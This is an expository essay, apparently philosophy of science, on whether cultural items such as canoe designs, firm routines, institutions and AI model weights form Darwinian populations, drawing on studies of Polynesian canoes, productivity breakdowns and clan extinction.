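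New codes appeared much more slowly after about 1870, while new combinations continued to appear at a steady rate. About 60% of patents introduced a combination of codes that no earlier patent had, and the rest reused an existing one. The list now has about 161,000 codes, which could form some 13 billion pairs, although many would be useless, such as the espresso-making toothbrush that Youn and colleagues give as an example.

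These figures do not measure how many parents an invention has. The codes describe only the functions relevant to an invention's novelty, not which earlier machines the inventor studied. If an inventor adds a feature with a fifth code to a machine with four, the patent counts as a new combination, although the result may be a slightly modified copy of one machine. The 40% of patents that reuse a combination look even more like ordinary descent with modification. Combination is clearly common in invention, but most inventions could still have one main parent.

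### How much merging heredity can bear

The usual reply to Kroeber and Gould is that biological lineages merge too. Bacteria can pick up genes from unrelated bacteria, including genes for antibiotic resistance. A bacterium that acquires such a gene and then divides leaves two resistant daughters, and where the antibiotic is present its descendants will outnumber the rest. No single tree describes the ancestry of both the cells and the gene, but each daughter resembles its parent, and selection requires nothing more. Gray, Greenhill and Ross make the broader point that biological evolution, like cultural evolution, is often far from tree-like.

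Gould's rule also has exceptions among plants and animals. Mitochondria, the parts of a cell that carry out respiration, descend from free-living bacteria that moved into other cells between about 2.2 and 1.5 billion years ago. Even when species only branch, their genes may have different histories. Evans and colleagues report that about 30% of the human genome does not fit the accepted tree of the great apes, in which chimpanzees are our closest relatives.

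The example of bacteria shows that selection can work without a tree of descent, but it doesn't follow that artifacts are like bacteria. A bacterium that picks up one foreign gene still has thousands of genes from its parent cell, while a new machine may take its frame, motor and controls from three different sources.

Moderate borrowing does little harm to reconstructions of descent. Evans and colleagues describe simulations of evolving languages in which researchers could still recover nearly the right tree when languages borrowed about 15% of their traits every thousand years. The reconstructions were less accurate when a few branches did most of the borrowing. Cornet makers, who could adopt a rival's improvement at once, probably borrowed far faster than the simulated languages did.

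For selection, the number of sources matters less than whether the borrowed parts depend on one another. If each part contributes separately to a product's success, parts from the most popular products become more common, however many products each maker borrows from. Merging disrupts selection more when parts work only as a set. Suppose a successful machine has five such parts, and a new machine takes each part at random from one of two earlier machines, including the successful one. The new machine has a (1/2)⁵, or one in 32, chance of getting the whole set. With ten source machines, the chance is one in 100,000. Makers can avoid this by copying the whole set from one machine, and they have good reason to if they know that the parts depend on one another.

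At the extreme, makers would treat all existing products as a single stock of parts and choose each part on its merits. No product would be the parent of another, but the parts could still have parents. Later makers would copy a good valve into more new instruments than a poor one. Godfrey-Smith's framework allows this, because genes and other fragments of organisms can themselves form Darwinian populations.

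Evans and colleagues describe a similar range for whole cultures, which they take from Boyd and others. A culture might be as cohesive as a vertebrate species, have an inherited core surrounded by borrowed traits, consist of several clusters with separate histories, or be a loose collection of short-lived items. The psalteries look like the third case if their construction and symbolism came from different sources.

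But parts of artifacts are less distinct than genes. A valve is itself an assembly of smaller parts, and a maker who moves it to another instrument may have to change its size or the tubing around it. Selection on valves also doesn't show whether cornets form a Darwinian population. They do so only to the extent that makers model new cornets on particular old ones and keep most of their features.

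## Has selection on tools and designs been observed?

Boat builders often model new boats on particular old ones. In 1908 the French philosopher Alain argued that they always do, and that a badly made boat sinks after a voyage or two, so nobody copies it. He concluded that "it is the sea herself who fashions the boats". This is a good argument that selection could happen, but to show that it did, someone would have to find that certain designs were copied more than others because of their features.

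A design can also become more common by chance, because makers keep altering other designs to be more like it, or because it is easier to learn. If half the apprentices who learn a complicated knot remember it as a simpler one, the simpler knot spreads even if nobody prefers it. Nettle's simulations of singing showed that such processes can leave almost identical records.

The shape of a sales curve is also weak evidence of selection. A successful product's market share typically rises slowly, then quickly, and then levels off. Selection would make the share of thin pots in the village follow such a curve. But Houkes describes a widely used model, published by Frank Bass in 1969, in which a few innovators buy a new product first and imitators follow. This model produces a similar curve, although its products have no offspring and do not differ in fitness. Several rival models produce the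 curve too, and Houkes reports that existing data are too limited to distinguish between them.

The best evidence would be a record of which designs each maker could have copied, which one they copied, and what they changed. Experimenters can collect this in a laboratory, but historians and archaeologists usually have only the finished objects and have to infer from them what was copied and changed.

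### Canoes on eleven groups of islands

The best-known attempt to observe selection on tools and designs is Rogers and Ehrlich's *Natural selection and cultural rates of change* (2008). People from a single cultural group began to settle Polynesia 2,500 to 3,000 years ago, and their descendants spread to islands so far apart that canoe designs could diverge. Rogers and Ehrlich compared the canoes of ten Polynesian island groups and Fiji, using descriptions that Haddon and Hornell compiled in the 1930s from explorers' accounts and museum pieces.

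They recorded which of 134 canoe traits each island group had. Of these, 96 were functional, such as the shape of the keel or the way builders lashed on the outrigger, a float alongside the hull that keeps a canoe from capsizing. The other 38 were symbolic, such as painted paddles, shell inlay and carved figureheads.

For each pair of island groups, they divided the number of traits that only one of the two had by the number that at least one of them had. If one group has eight traits, another has six, and they share four, then six of the ten traits differ and the distance between the groups is 0.6. Within each pair, both kinds of trait had had the same amount of time to diverge, so a larger distance for one kind implied that it had changed faster.

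Functional traits changed more slowly. To check whether chance could explain the difference, Rogers and Ehrlich randomly reassigned the traits to the two categories 10,000 times. Only 56 of these random divisions produced a difference as extreme as the real one. They inferred that functional traits had mostly been under negative selection, which removes harmful new variants and so slows change. A bad canoe could be deadly, and some simulations suggest that long voyages may have killed around half of the people who attempted them.

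One weakness of this test is that Rogers and Ehrlich predicted only that the two rates would differ. If functional traits had changed faster, they would have inferred positive selection, in which useful novelties spread. Only a finding of no difference would have counted against selection.

Slow change also has other explanations. Shennan, in *Canoes and cultural evolution*, a commentary published alongside the study, notes that either most innovations failed or builders produced very few of them. Only the first is selection. Builders may also have copied lashings more carefully than carvings because their lives depended on the lashings. Rogers and Ehrlich themselves suggest that islanders may have changed their decorations on purpose to distinguish themselves from other groups. Decoration would then have changed unusually fast, and the hulls might have changed at an ordinary rate without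 any selection.

The pattern also appears outside canoes. *Cultural extinction in evolutionary perspective* cites comparative studies in which traits tied to the natural environment changed more slowly than traits tied to social life. It too suggests natural selection only as a possible reason.

Rogers and Ehrlich also found that island groups with similar hulls were no more likely than others to have similar decorations. This surprised Shennan, because the first settlers would have brought both in the same canoes. He inferred that selection on the hulls had been strong enough to hide the evidence of their descent. However, *Cultural transmission, networks, and clusters among Austronesian-speaking peoples* reports that neither structure nor decoration fits a pattern of family descent, and selection on hulls cannot explain why the decorations don't fit.

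### What a second analysis changed

Beheim and Bell (2011), in *Inheritance, ecology and the evolution of the canoes of east Oceania*, reanalyzed the same data. They merged or dropped many traits for practical reasons of canoe design, leaving 65. They asked which of three factors best predicts an island group's traits, instead of comparing rates of change. The factors were the traits of the region its settlers had come from, the local environment, and the traits of its later trading partners.

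They compared 27 statistical models and gave each a weight, which measures its share of the support among the models tested. The four best models all combined inheritance with environment, and together they received 99% of the weight. The top model received 67% and used only the order of settlement and the type of island, such as a low coral atoll or a high volcanic island with a reef.

In Beheim and Bell's study of canoes, trade between islands added almost no explanatory power. This result is suspect because oral histories give strong evidence that one type of sailing rig, which lets the crew swap bow and stern to sail against the wind, spread from Fiji to islands that people had already settled. Beheim and Bell acknowledge that their failure to detect this may reflect their sample and coding more than the history of canoes.

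Where settlement order had a clear effect, traits common in the region colonists came from were less likely to appear on the new islands, the opposite of what we would expect if colonists had simply copied the canoes they arrived in. Beheim and Bell link this to losses on large, high islands. Most Polynesian timber was so narrow that a plain dugout capsized easily without a float or a second hull. New Zealand had trees big enough to make these unnecessary, and both designs eventually disappeared there. New Zealand has only 23 of the 65 traits and Hawaii 24, compared with 34 in Fiji.

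Some of this apparent loss may come from the way scholars recorded canoes. Anthropologists were mainly interested in how designs had travelled across Polynesia, so they may have neglected designs found only in Hawaii or New Zealand. An island group with many designs of its own would then seem to have few.

Rogers and Ehrlich's result suggested that functional traits changed little because departures from good designs failed. In Beheim and Bell's reanalysis, these traits also depended on where the builders lived. Selection could explain this, because a low hull that works in a lagoon may be swamped in the open sea. But redesign could also explain it, because a Maori builder with a huge tree trunk could have seen that the canoe needed no outrigger and left it off. Beheim and Bell do not argue for or against any particular evolutionary process.

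They also could not really test the contrast between functional and decorative traits. None of their models predicted the decorative traits well, but only four of their 65 traits were decorative, compared with 38 of the original 134.

### Drowned crews and rejected designs

Shennan points out that if some canoe designs did leave more copies because they worked better, this could have happened in two ways. People with bad canoes may have drowned more often, and their designs may have been lost with them. Or everyone may have come home, and builders may have copied the canoes that had performed best.

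Suppose a fleet has equal numbers of deep and shallow canoes. Each year, 10% of the deep ones and 30% of the shallow ones sink with their crews, and the surviving crews replace the losses with canoes of the same type as their own. Deep canoes make up 56% of the fleet after one year and more than 90% after nine. Now suppose instead that no canoes sink, but shallow ones are slower, and three out of four builders copy a deep canoe. Three-quarters of new canoes are then deep from the first year.

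The drownings are natural selection among people, who differ in a trait they learned from others. They are also selection among canoes, since nobody copies a sunken canoe. When builders choose not to copy a slow canoe, selection acts only on the canoes, and the builders may have as many children as anyone else. If a builder sees that a shallow canoe handles poorly and makes her next one deeper, the improvement is guided variation and belongs in the transmission term of the Price equation.

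Shennan thinks copying could change canoe designs far faster than drowning could, so the speed of change could help to tell the two apart. Measuring that speed would require dated canoes, whereas Rogers and Ehrlich had to infer rates from differences between islands. Shennan also suggests experiments to test whether particular features make a canoe work better. These would show why a feature might have spread, but not that builders copied it for that reason.

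Rogers and Ehrlich accept that builders' choices could explain their result. They expect those choices to have favored the same designs as natural selection, since people would have taken care to keep canoes that worked. This is reasonable, but it makes the effects of choice and natural selection harder to separate. *Agentic processes in cultural evolution* calls it "entirely plausible" that voyagers with better boats more often survived to pass on their designs, and the canoe evidence doesn't establish much more than that.

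### Random copying

Before attributing change to selection, researchers need to know how much change to expect without it. The usual baseline is random copying, in which each maker copies an existing item without regard to its features. Designs still become more or less common by chance, just as ten tosses of a fair coin often give more heads than tails. Shennan compares this to genetic drift, the random change in the frequencies of genes.

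In a village that always has 100 pots, half of them thin, random copying typically moves the share of thin pots by about 5 percentage points in a generation. The chance that the share rises to 60% or more is about 3%, compared with about 25% in a village with 20 pots. These changes accumulate, so after ten generations the share in the larger village is typically about 15 points from where it started.

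If potters favour thin pots three to two, the share of thin pots rises from 50% to 60% in one generation and to over 98% in ten. Random copying in the larger village would only occasionally produce the first rise and hardly ever the second. Weaker selection is much harder to detect. If potters favour thin pots by only 5%, the share is expected to rise by 1.2 percentage points in the first generation, which is too little to distinguish from random movements.

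*Agentic processes in cultural evolution* adds that a few very influential people can make a population behave as if it were smaller. If 100 potters all learn from the same five masters, which designs spread depends heavily on which ones those five happen to use. Even harmful variants can spread by chance in small populations.

Hahn and Bentley (2003), in *Drift as a mechanism for cultural change*, applied the random-copying baseline to first names in the twentieth-century United States. In each decade a few names were very common and most were rare. The distribution kept much the same shape even though particular names rose and fell. A simulation in which people copied names at random, and occasionally introduced a new one, produced the same shape.

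Parents clearly do not choose names at random, and many spend months on the decision. The population can still look random if their preferences cancel out. For example, if half of all parents favour popular names and the other half avoid them equally strongly, the totals look as if nobody had a preference. A match therefore shows only that the distribution of names contains no sign of a shared preference. A particular name may still have spread because people liked its sound.

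A mismatch with the baseline is not much more informative than a match. If common designs are more common than the baseline predicts, people may be conforming to the majority, copying a prestigious person, or choosing a design that works better. The first two may have nothing to do with the design's features. A mismatch can also come from the sample, because archaeologists often find pots from several generations mixed in one layer, and such a mixture can depart from the baseline even if every potter copied at random.

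Shennan says it is also not yet known whether the canoes' symbolic traits changed by drift or because people deliberately made them different.

### When car models disappear

Industrial products are better documented than canoes. *Competition and extinction explain the evolution of diversity in American automobiles* (Gjesfjeld et al., 2016) applied a method that palaeontologists developed for fossils to American car and truck models made between 1896 and 2014. It treated the start and end of a model's production like the first and last appearances of a species. The rates at which models appeared and disappeared both fell about fourfold over the period, and in the last 30 years more models disappeared than appeared. Competition between models explained the changes in these rates better than oil prices or economic growth did.

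This result is relevant because competition is a feature of paradigm Darwinian populations. But rates of appearance and disappearance measure turnover, which can be the same with or without selection. If five of the ten car models on sale disappear within a decade, the extinction rate is the same whether those five used the most fuel or their makers went bankrupt for unrelated reasons. To find selection, researchers would have to relate each model's survival to its features, and then show that designers based later cars on the survivors.

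A model's recorded lifespan also depends on what its maker calls it. If a company improves a car slightly and renames it, the records show one extinction and one new model, although the design has continued. A complete redesign that keeps the old name is recorded as part of one long-lived model.

Lasting a long time is different from leaving many copies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a model by Strimling, Enquist and Eriksson in which variants differ both in how readily people learn them and in how long people keep using them. For example, a cook may learn dozens of recipes and return to only a few. Those few become common in her kitchen because she keeps cooking them, even if nobody learns them from her.

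### What the word "selection" adds

Selection is hard to separate from other causes of cultural change, so perhaps researchers should describe that change without it. Joseph Fracchia and Richard Lewontin argued in 1999 that culture has no counterpart to biological reproduction or natural selection. In their view, evolutionary accounts of culture leave out the power relations and particular circumstances that explain why it changes. They would explain the loss of New Zealand's outriggers, for instance, through the history of the Maori rather than through a general theory of design.

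Shennan replies that history matters to culture as it does to life in general, through its effects on processes such as selection and drift. The canoe evidence partly supports both sides. The best models required the order of settlement, a fact about Polynesian history, but also the type of island, which affected canoes in a similar way in different places. Fracchia and Lewontin's doubt about how much selection explains is harder to answer than their denial that it occurs at all, which seems too strong because people in experiments copy some items more than others because of their content.

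Lewontin set a useful standard for this question in 1974, which Baravalle (2021) cites in *Darwinism Without Selection*. He required an evolutionary theory to supply both rules for how a system changes and an account of the material causes of the change. Theorists of culture have many equations that meet the first requirement. The canoe studies show how difficult the second can be to meet, because different causes fit the same data.

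Tim Lewens thinks the best-known theorists of cultural evolution don't need to claim that selection acts on cultural items. On his reading, Boyd and Richerson mostly ask what happens to a whole population when many people with certain habits of learning interact, an approach he calls population thinking. Baravalle quotes him on a model by Henrich and Boyd in which people who conform to the majority tend to do better than those who learn alone or copy someone at random. The model depends on how people learn, and Lewens finds no struggle between cultural traits in it.

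The people of Tasmania lost many of their tools after the island was cut off from mainland Australia. Henrich explained the loss with a model like the one of arrow makers, in which skill declines if the group is too small.

Houkes objects that population thinking has to add to what researchers already know. The philosopher Elliott Sober had asked whether social scientists are already good at it intuitively, in which case formal models would not change their explanations. Henrich also built a model of how innovations spread, but Houkes thinks it mostly brought to anthropology what technology forecasters had known for decades. He rates the Tasmanian model more highly, but notes that critics have pointed to small populations with complex tools, and that population size has a weaker effect under more realistic assumptions.

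Houkes would therefore keep selection on cultural items as a hypothesis. In his account, natural selection among people favoured certain ways of learning, and selection among items such as arrowheads then refined those items over many generations. Together, these two processes could explain how people came to live in deserts and on Arctic coasts with equipment that no individual could have invented. Houkes admits that the hypothesis may be false, but he considers it worth the risk because it would explain more.

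Both philosophers may draw the line between population thinking and selection too sharply. In the Tasmanian model, which Houkes counts as one without selection on cultural items, every learner copies the most skilled person in the group. Only that person's technique is passed on, which is an extreme case of unequal copying, and the Price equation would record it in the selection term. The model lacks selection only if a teacher's technique and a learner's copy of it do not count as parent and offspring.

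In *Cultural selection* (2024), Lewens accepts selection as one explanatory resource among several but denies that it is necessary to explain why cultural practices work so well. His main case is the processing that makes manioc safe to eat. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Henrich argues that no single person could have worked out the method, because the bitter taste disappears before the root is safe and the symptoms of poisoning appear long after the meal. A gradual process like natural selection, in which nobody has to understand the whole method, therefore seems a better explanation.

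Lewens examines why Tukanoan people in Amazonia wait two days before cooking manioc bread. He argues that blind imitation cannot explain how effective techniques arose, and that people's judgement and a widespread taste for fermented food also played a part. If he is right, people may have started waiting partly because they liked the result, and selection would at most explain why the habit spread and lasted.

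## Do firms and institutions reproduce or only persist?

A way of preparing manioc lasts for centuries because new cooks keep learning it from old ones. A university or a brewery can last as long without producing a successor, by replacing its staff and buildings a few at a time. Breweries differ, and some do better than others. But natural selection in Lewontin's sense also requires reproduction, and it is not obvious what a brewery's offspring would be.

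### Routines and the firms that carry them

The economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter compared a firm's routines to genes in their 1982 book *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change*. They used "routine" to mean any regular and predictable pattern of behaviour in a firm, such as how a shop reorders stock or a bank decides on loans. On this view, a brewery's routines can reproduce when other breweries copy them, even if the brewery itself has no offspring.

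*The Firm as an Interactor* (Hodgson and Knudsen, 2004) applies Hull's distinction between replicators and interactors to firms. It treats routines as the replicators and firms as the interactors, whose success or failure determines which routines spread. They treat a routine as a capacity rather than a behaviour, since a factory's routines still exist on a Sunday when nobody is working. The capacity belongs to a group. Each employee has habits that other people's actions trigger, as a waiter's call prompts a cook to start the next dish, so an employee who leaves takes away only part of the routine.

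Routines pass from firm to firm when employees change jobs, consultants carry methods between clients, or managers imitate a competitor. Hodgson and Knudsen judge these cases by Sperber's three conditions for replication and a fourth, added by Aunger, that one thing must become two. They conclude that routines meet all four, but concede that routines are far less durable than genes and are copied far less faithfully.

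This seems unjustified for some of their cases. They count a law that imposes a routine on many firms as one way for routines to spread. But those firms all follow the same legal text, so their routines are related as siblings, not as parent and offspring, like hammer heads cast from one pattern.

Their test for an interactor is roughly whether its parts share its fate. For a firm to pass, its routines must be almost certain to disappear if it closes, and things outside it must be almost certain to survive. The firm's properties must also affect how many copies its routines leave. Employees' personal habits are not among the firm's replicators, because employees take them to other jobs. A team within the firm usually fails because it depends too heavily on the firm.

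Mergers make the test harder to apply. Hodgson and Knudsen compare an acquired firm to Jonah, who stayed alive inside the whale, and are inclined to say that such a firm has not expired. But they also report that teams and routines seldom survive a merger intact, so a firm can survive in their sense after losing most of what made it different from its competitors.

### Franchises and spin-offs

Franchise chains come closest to producing offspring in large numbers. When a coffee chain opens a new outlet, it reproduces the menu, the layout, the training and the steps staff follow to make a drink. A reader commenting on *Routines or Practices?* (Organizations and Markets, 2007) points to work by the organisational learning researcher Linda Argote on how franchises use routines to keep control and replicate themselves, and how they learn over time.

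An outlet's parent may still be hard to identify. If head office trains every new outlet from one manual, the outlets are siblings and the manual is the parent. If it models new outlets on its most successful one and sends staff from there to train the new staff, the successful outlet is a parent. In both cases, the expansion can count as reproduction in a population of outlets but as growth in a population of companies, since the company that owns the brand has only become larger.

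Spin-offs produce separate firms. Suppose two brewers leave a brewery to start their own, taking the old brewery's fermentation schedule and its way of dividing up the work. The new brewery resembles the old one because its founders learned their trade there, and it can outlive the old one and have spin-offs of its own. But founders often leave because they dislike how their employer does things, so they may copy some routines and deliberately reverse others. If the founders come from different breweries, the new one has more than one parent.

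A large number of spin-offs does not show that selection favours good routines. A badly run brewery may drive out more of its staff than a well-run one and so have more spin-offs. If those spin-offs keep its bad routines, selection will favour the routines that make breweries unpleasant to work in.

Most firms have no spin-offs or franchises. A bakery opens, grows or shrinks for some years, and closes. Its routines may change a lot in that time, because staff revise them while using them. If flour arrives late one morning, the bakers might change the order of their work, prefer the new order, and keep it. After ten years of such changes, the morning routine may share only its name with the original, though nobody has copied it into another bakery.

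Hodgson and Knudsen accept that selection cannot work if such changes are too frequent or haphazard. They cite the sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman, who hold that selection among organisations takes place around deeply embedded, durable rules. A bakery, for example, might change its morning routine many times but keep its rule of never selling yesterday's bread. As Hodgson and Knudsen say, it is an empirical question whether firms preserve enough of their rules for selection to act on.

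### The dispute over generalized Darwinism

Hodgson and Knudsen's account belongs to generalized Darwinism, another name for the universal Darwinism that Dawkins promoted. The economists Ulrich Witt and Christian Cordes object that its principles come from biology and direct attention to the wrong features of an economy. They also object that people innovate with foresight. They favour what Witt calls the continuity hypothesis, which holds that natural selection shaped the innate dispositions with which people began to build economies, but that economies have since changed in their own ways as people invent things and learn from one another.

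The defenders answer that general principles are compatible with detailed explanations. Hodgson and Knudsen expect every application to include its own account of how people learn and invent, and they deny that economics reduces to biology. They argue that a complete explanation must include selection even where people pass on improvements they made themselves.

Hodgson and Knudsen acknowledge that Darwinian theory "explains little on its own". This answers the charge that they ignore human invention, but it also makes the theory less ambitious. If nearly all the detail comes from psychology and economic history, Witt and Cordes can fairly ask what the Darwinian framework contributed. It can provide a way to measure how much of an industry's progress came from selection.

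### Better firms and bigger firms

The Price equation applies to an industry if each firm counts as its own successor. Here z is a firm's productivity, w is the factor by which its share of the industry grew or shrank, and each firm is weighted by its starting share. The selection term measures how far productive firms gained share from unproductive ones, and the transmission term measures improvement inside firms.

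Suppose two bakeries each employ half of a town's bakers. One makes 10 loaves per hour of work and the other makes 20, so the town averages 15. Five years later the first still makes 10 but employs 40% of the bakers. The second now makes 25 and employs 60%. The town's average has risen by 4, to 19.

If neither bakery had improved, the shift of bakers would have raised the average by 1. If no bakers had moved, the improvement would have raised it by 2.5. The remaining 0.5 arose because the bakery that improved was also the one that grew. Economists disagree about where to put this overlap:

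| Method | Shift between bakeries | Improvement inside bakeries | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap kept separate | 1 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Price equation | 1 | 3 | none |
| Average of starting and final values | 1.25 | 2.75 | none |

The choice also affects results for real industries. In 2001 Lucia Foster, John Haltiwanger and C. J. Krizan published a breakdown of productivity growth in United States manufacturing between 1977 and 1987. They used census records of individual plants and measured productivity as output relative to all inputs combined. When they kept the overlap separate, improvement inside continuing plants accounted for 48% of the growth, shifts between those plants for −8%, the overlap for 34%, and the opening and closing of plants for 26%. When they used averages of starting and final values, improvement inside continuing plants accounted for 65%, shifts between those plants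 for 10%, and openings and closures for 25%.

Selection among the continuing plants thus appears slightly harmful by one method and slightly helpful by the other. Errors in the records may explain part of the discrepancy. If a plant overstates its output in the first year, it appears larger and more productive than it was, and when the error disappears, it seems to be a productive plant that lost share. Averaging the two years reduces this effect. By either method, improvement inside plants mattered much more than shifts in share between the plants that stayed open.

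Openings and closures contribute about a quarter, and this share hardly depends on the method. Closing an unproductive plant is a form of selection. A new plant might be the offspring of an old one, if its owners copied a plant that worked well, or it might have a new design. Productivity figures alone don't show which of these happened, and a plant that doubles in size affects them in much the same way as one that gives rise to a second.

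### Three ways to become more common

The biologist Leigh Van Valen distinguished three modes of selection, which Nejad Kourki applies to human societies in *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution* (2025). In the reproductive mode, successful individuals leave more offspring. In the growth mode, they get bigger. For example, an aspen can take over a hillside by sending up new trunks from its roots and spreading faster than other aspens. In the survival mode, successful individuals last longer. A single-celled organism that can shut itself inside a protective cyst may outlast its competitors without growing or dividing.

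Nejad Kourki agrees with the biologist Daniel McShea that human societies mostly grow and seldom reproduce, and that only reproduction builds complex adaptations. The philosopher Kim Sterelny similarly argues that if a group's success includes the people who join it, that success is growth, and that a large tree is not fitter just because it has more cells. McShea admits that his judgement is impressionistic, since nobody has compared rates of reproduction, growth and survival in societies with those in organisms.

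The comparison with a tree fits some organisations better than others. A tree's cells carry nearly the same genes, so adding cells gives selection little more variation to act on. The outlets of a franchise, however, can try different routines at the same time, and head office can spread the ones that work. A chain that allows this can accumulate improvements by selection among its outlets, even if the chain itself never reproduces.

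### Clans in New Guinea

Theories of cultural group selection apply similar reasoning to whole societies. Darwin proposed that a tribe whose members were loyal and ready to help one another would defeat most other tribes. A genetic version of this idea is difficult to defend because migration mixes genes and soon makes neighbouring groups alike. Cultural differences can last longer, because migrants may adopt the customs of the group they join. Richerson, Boyd and Henrich (2003), in *Cultural Evolution of Human Cooperation*, therefore rely on group selection acting on culture, alongside individual self-interest and other forces, to explain why people cooperate on a large scale.

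A custom can spread between groups through imitation or through differences in the groups' success. *Evidence of cultural group selection in territorial lobstering in Maine* illustrates both with gangs of lobster fishers. Neighbours can imitate a gang's use of radio because they can see the antennas on its boats. A good system of bookkeeping is hidden from them, but it can still spread if gangs without one tend to fail and gangs with one expand or multiply. Carlos Santana and colleagues (2016) note that less successful groups typically copy only some of a successful group's traits, so the group as a whole has not reproduced.

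The second way depends on how often groups fail. For *Can Group-Functional Behaviors Evolve by Cultural Group Selection?*, Soltis, Boyd and Richerson (1995) collected evidence from New Guinea, where ethnographers had recorded frequent warfare between small groups. Turchin reports their figures in *The New Guinea Puzzle*. Among the Mae Enga, 18% of clans disappeared in each 25-year generation, usually after losing a war. Across the peoples in the study, the rate ranged from 1.6% to 31.3%, with a median of 16.7%.

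These rates limit how fast group selection can work. Suppose that 16.7% of clans without a useful custom disappear in each generation, clans with the custom never do, and the survivors replace the lost clans with daughter clans like themselves. The ratio of clans with the custom to clans without it then grows by a fifth per generation. The custom would take about 24 generations, or 600 years, to spread from 10% of clans to 90%, and about 930 years to reach 90% from 1%. At the highest recorded rate, the rise from 10% to 90% would take about 300 years, and at the lowest almost 7,000. Soltis and his colleagues estimated that a single beneficial trait would take at least 500 to 1,000 years to spread.

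The assumptions in this calculation favour selection. Real customs rarely offer complete protection, and most members of a defeated clan survived and moved in with relatives in other clans. If they kept their old customs, they made the remaining clans more like the one that had disappeared.

Turchin also points out that a clan is a very small unit. Clans mostly fought other clans that spoke the same language, and the larger language groups hardly ever disappeared, which is one reason New Guinea still has more than a thousand languages. Selection among clans could therefore be fairly strong while selection among whole cultures was very weak. He contrasts New Guinea with the Eurasian steppe, where open country allowed one people after another to spread over thousands of kilometres.

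Whether several centuries is too slow depends on what the theory has to explain. Sterelny argues that foraging peoples seem to have adapted to new conditions faster than group selection could work, but Richerson and colleagues describe institutional change through most of human history as so slow that individuals could barely perceive it. Six hundred years per custom might be fast enough for the slow growth of clan law, but not for a people who must learn to hunt seals within a few generations of reaching an Arctic coast.

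Frequent extinction also reduces the variation that selection needs. *Modeling Effects of Local Extinctions on Culture Change and Diversity* modelled small Palaeolithic groups and found that high extinction rates reduced cultural diversity and slowed cumulative change. The traits in that model had no effect on survival, so it measures this loss without any effect of selection.

Smith (2020), in *Cultural group selection and human cooperation*, has no doubt that cultural groups compete. Larger and better-organised societies have repeatedly displaced smaller ones, as when farmers replaced foragers. He is less convinced that blind conformity keeps groups distinct, because people in experiments tend to copy whatever behaviour is most rewarding. People also redesign institutions to suit their own interests, which often coincide with the group's when groups are in conflict. Some apparent selection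 among groups may therefore be the result of people deliberately improving their own groups.

### Selection by survival alone

The philosopher Frédéric Bouchard and the biologist W. Ford Doolittle propose that selection does not need reproduction. If some things last longer than others because of their features, those features become more common among the survivors. Doolittle has extended the idea to the Earth's biosphere, which has no offspring and no rivals.

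Price's general theory of selection can accommodate entities that persist without reproducing. Hodgson and Knudsen explain that it covers both the selection of successors, as in Darwin's theory, and the selection of a subset, as when a shopper picks apples from a stall. Advocates of cultural group selection also define selection broadly. *Designing cultural multilevel selection research for sustainability science* counts a custom's effects on a group's survival, growth and reproduction as natural selection.

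Suppose a country has 1,000 abbeys, half of which keep a reserve fund, and nobody founds another. In each decade, 90% of the abbeys with a fund survive, but only 60% of those without. After fifty years, about 295 abbeys with a fund remain and 39 without, so differences in survival alone have raised the share with a fund from 50% to 88%. But the number of abbeys with a fund has fallen, and all those that remain had one from the start.

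Building up several such features is much harder. Suppose one abbey has a fund and would be safer still with an outside auditor, but any given abbey has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of hitting on this idea in a decade. Even if the abbey never closes, its chance of having an auditor after 110 years is about 1%. Now suppose abbeys send out monks to found daughter houses under the same rules, as Cistercian abbeys did in the Middle Ages, and the number of abbeys descended from the first doubles every decade. After a century, more than a thousand abbeys have a fund and could add an auditor. After 110 years, the chance that at least one has done so is 87%, and its daughter houses can then inherit both features.

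Doolittle replies that things that last longer have more time to acquire further safeguards. In the example, an abbey with a fund has more decades to think of an auditor than an abbey that soon closes. This allows some accumulation, but each abbey has to make all the discoveries itself. McShea makes the same point about societies, which cannot search for improvements in parallel without many offspring.

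Real abbeys can make useful changes deliberately rather than by luck. A treasurer who sees a neighbouring abbey ruined by fraud can hire an auditor the same year, and other treasurers can copy her. In this way, an institution that only persists can become very elaborate over a few centuries. Survival then helps explain why the institution still exists, but most of its useful features come from changes its members made or practices they copied from elsewhere.

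## Which parts of an AI system could be evolving individuals?

A chatbot can keep its name while its owners replace its parts. In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, the biologist Paul Rainey (2026) describes today's language models in this way, as infrastructure that companies keep retraining and updating, with "persistence without descent". This fairly describes a service such as ChatGPT. But people and programs copy several kinds of thing that the service depends on, and some of these may have offspring even if the service does not.

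A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its responses depend on its weights, usually billions of numbers that start out random. Training gradually adjusts them until the model predicts its training texts well. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further, often on a smaller set of examples such as medical questions, and produces a modified descendant.

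The finished weights are a file, which does nothing until a computer loads it. A running instance is one use of the weights, such as a single conversation. The weights normally don't change during use, so two instances of the same model differ only in the text they have received and produced. An agent is a model with tools, instructions and memory. A coding agent, for example, might run programs, follow a page of instructions about its role, and save notes in a file for later use.

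### Weights

A set of weights reproduces when someone copies or fine-tunes it. This is scaffolded reproduction, since people and computers do all the copying. Models differ in their weights, and a fine-tuned model usually keeps most of its parent's abilities, so there is both variation and heredity. The number of descendants may depend on how well the model answers, how much it costs to run, and whether its developer publishes the weights for anyone to fine-tune. Some published models have large family trees on Hugging Face.

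It makes more sense to count a model once and treat its fine-tuned versions as its offspring than to count every copy of the file as offspring. If a company loads one model onto 10,000 computers to serve more customers, the copies are siblings, like hammer heads cast from one pattern. The company may delete all 10,000 at once when it switches to a newer model.

The next version of a chatbot may not descend from the previous one in this sense. If the developer starts training again from random weights, the new model inherits no weights from the old one, even if the product keeps its name. It can still inherit something by training on text that the old model wrote. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez, Kovač et al., 2024) cites studies in which each model in a series learned from its predecessor's output. Some of these series lost the rarer outputs and collapsed towards the most likely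 ones.

### Design techniques

Developers also copy techniques from one another, such as attention, a calculation that lets a model give some words in a text more influence than others. The offspring of a technique are its uses in later models by developers who learned it from an earlier paper or program. Developers use different versions of attention, and they pass on the method of calculation, not the weights. A version may spread because it improves results, saves computing time, or comes from a famous laboratory. Like the valves that cornet makers borrowed, a technique can have a clear line of descent even if the models that use it combine parts from many sources.

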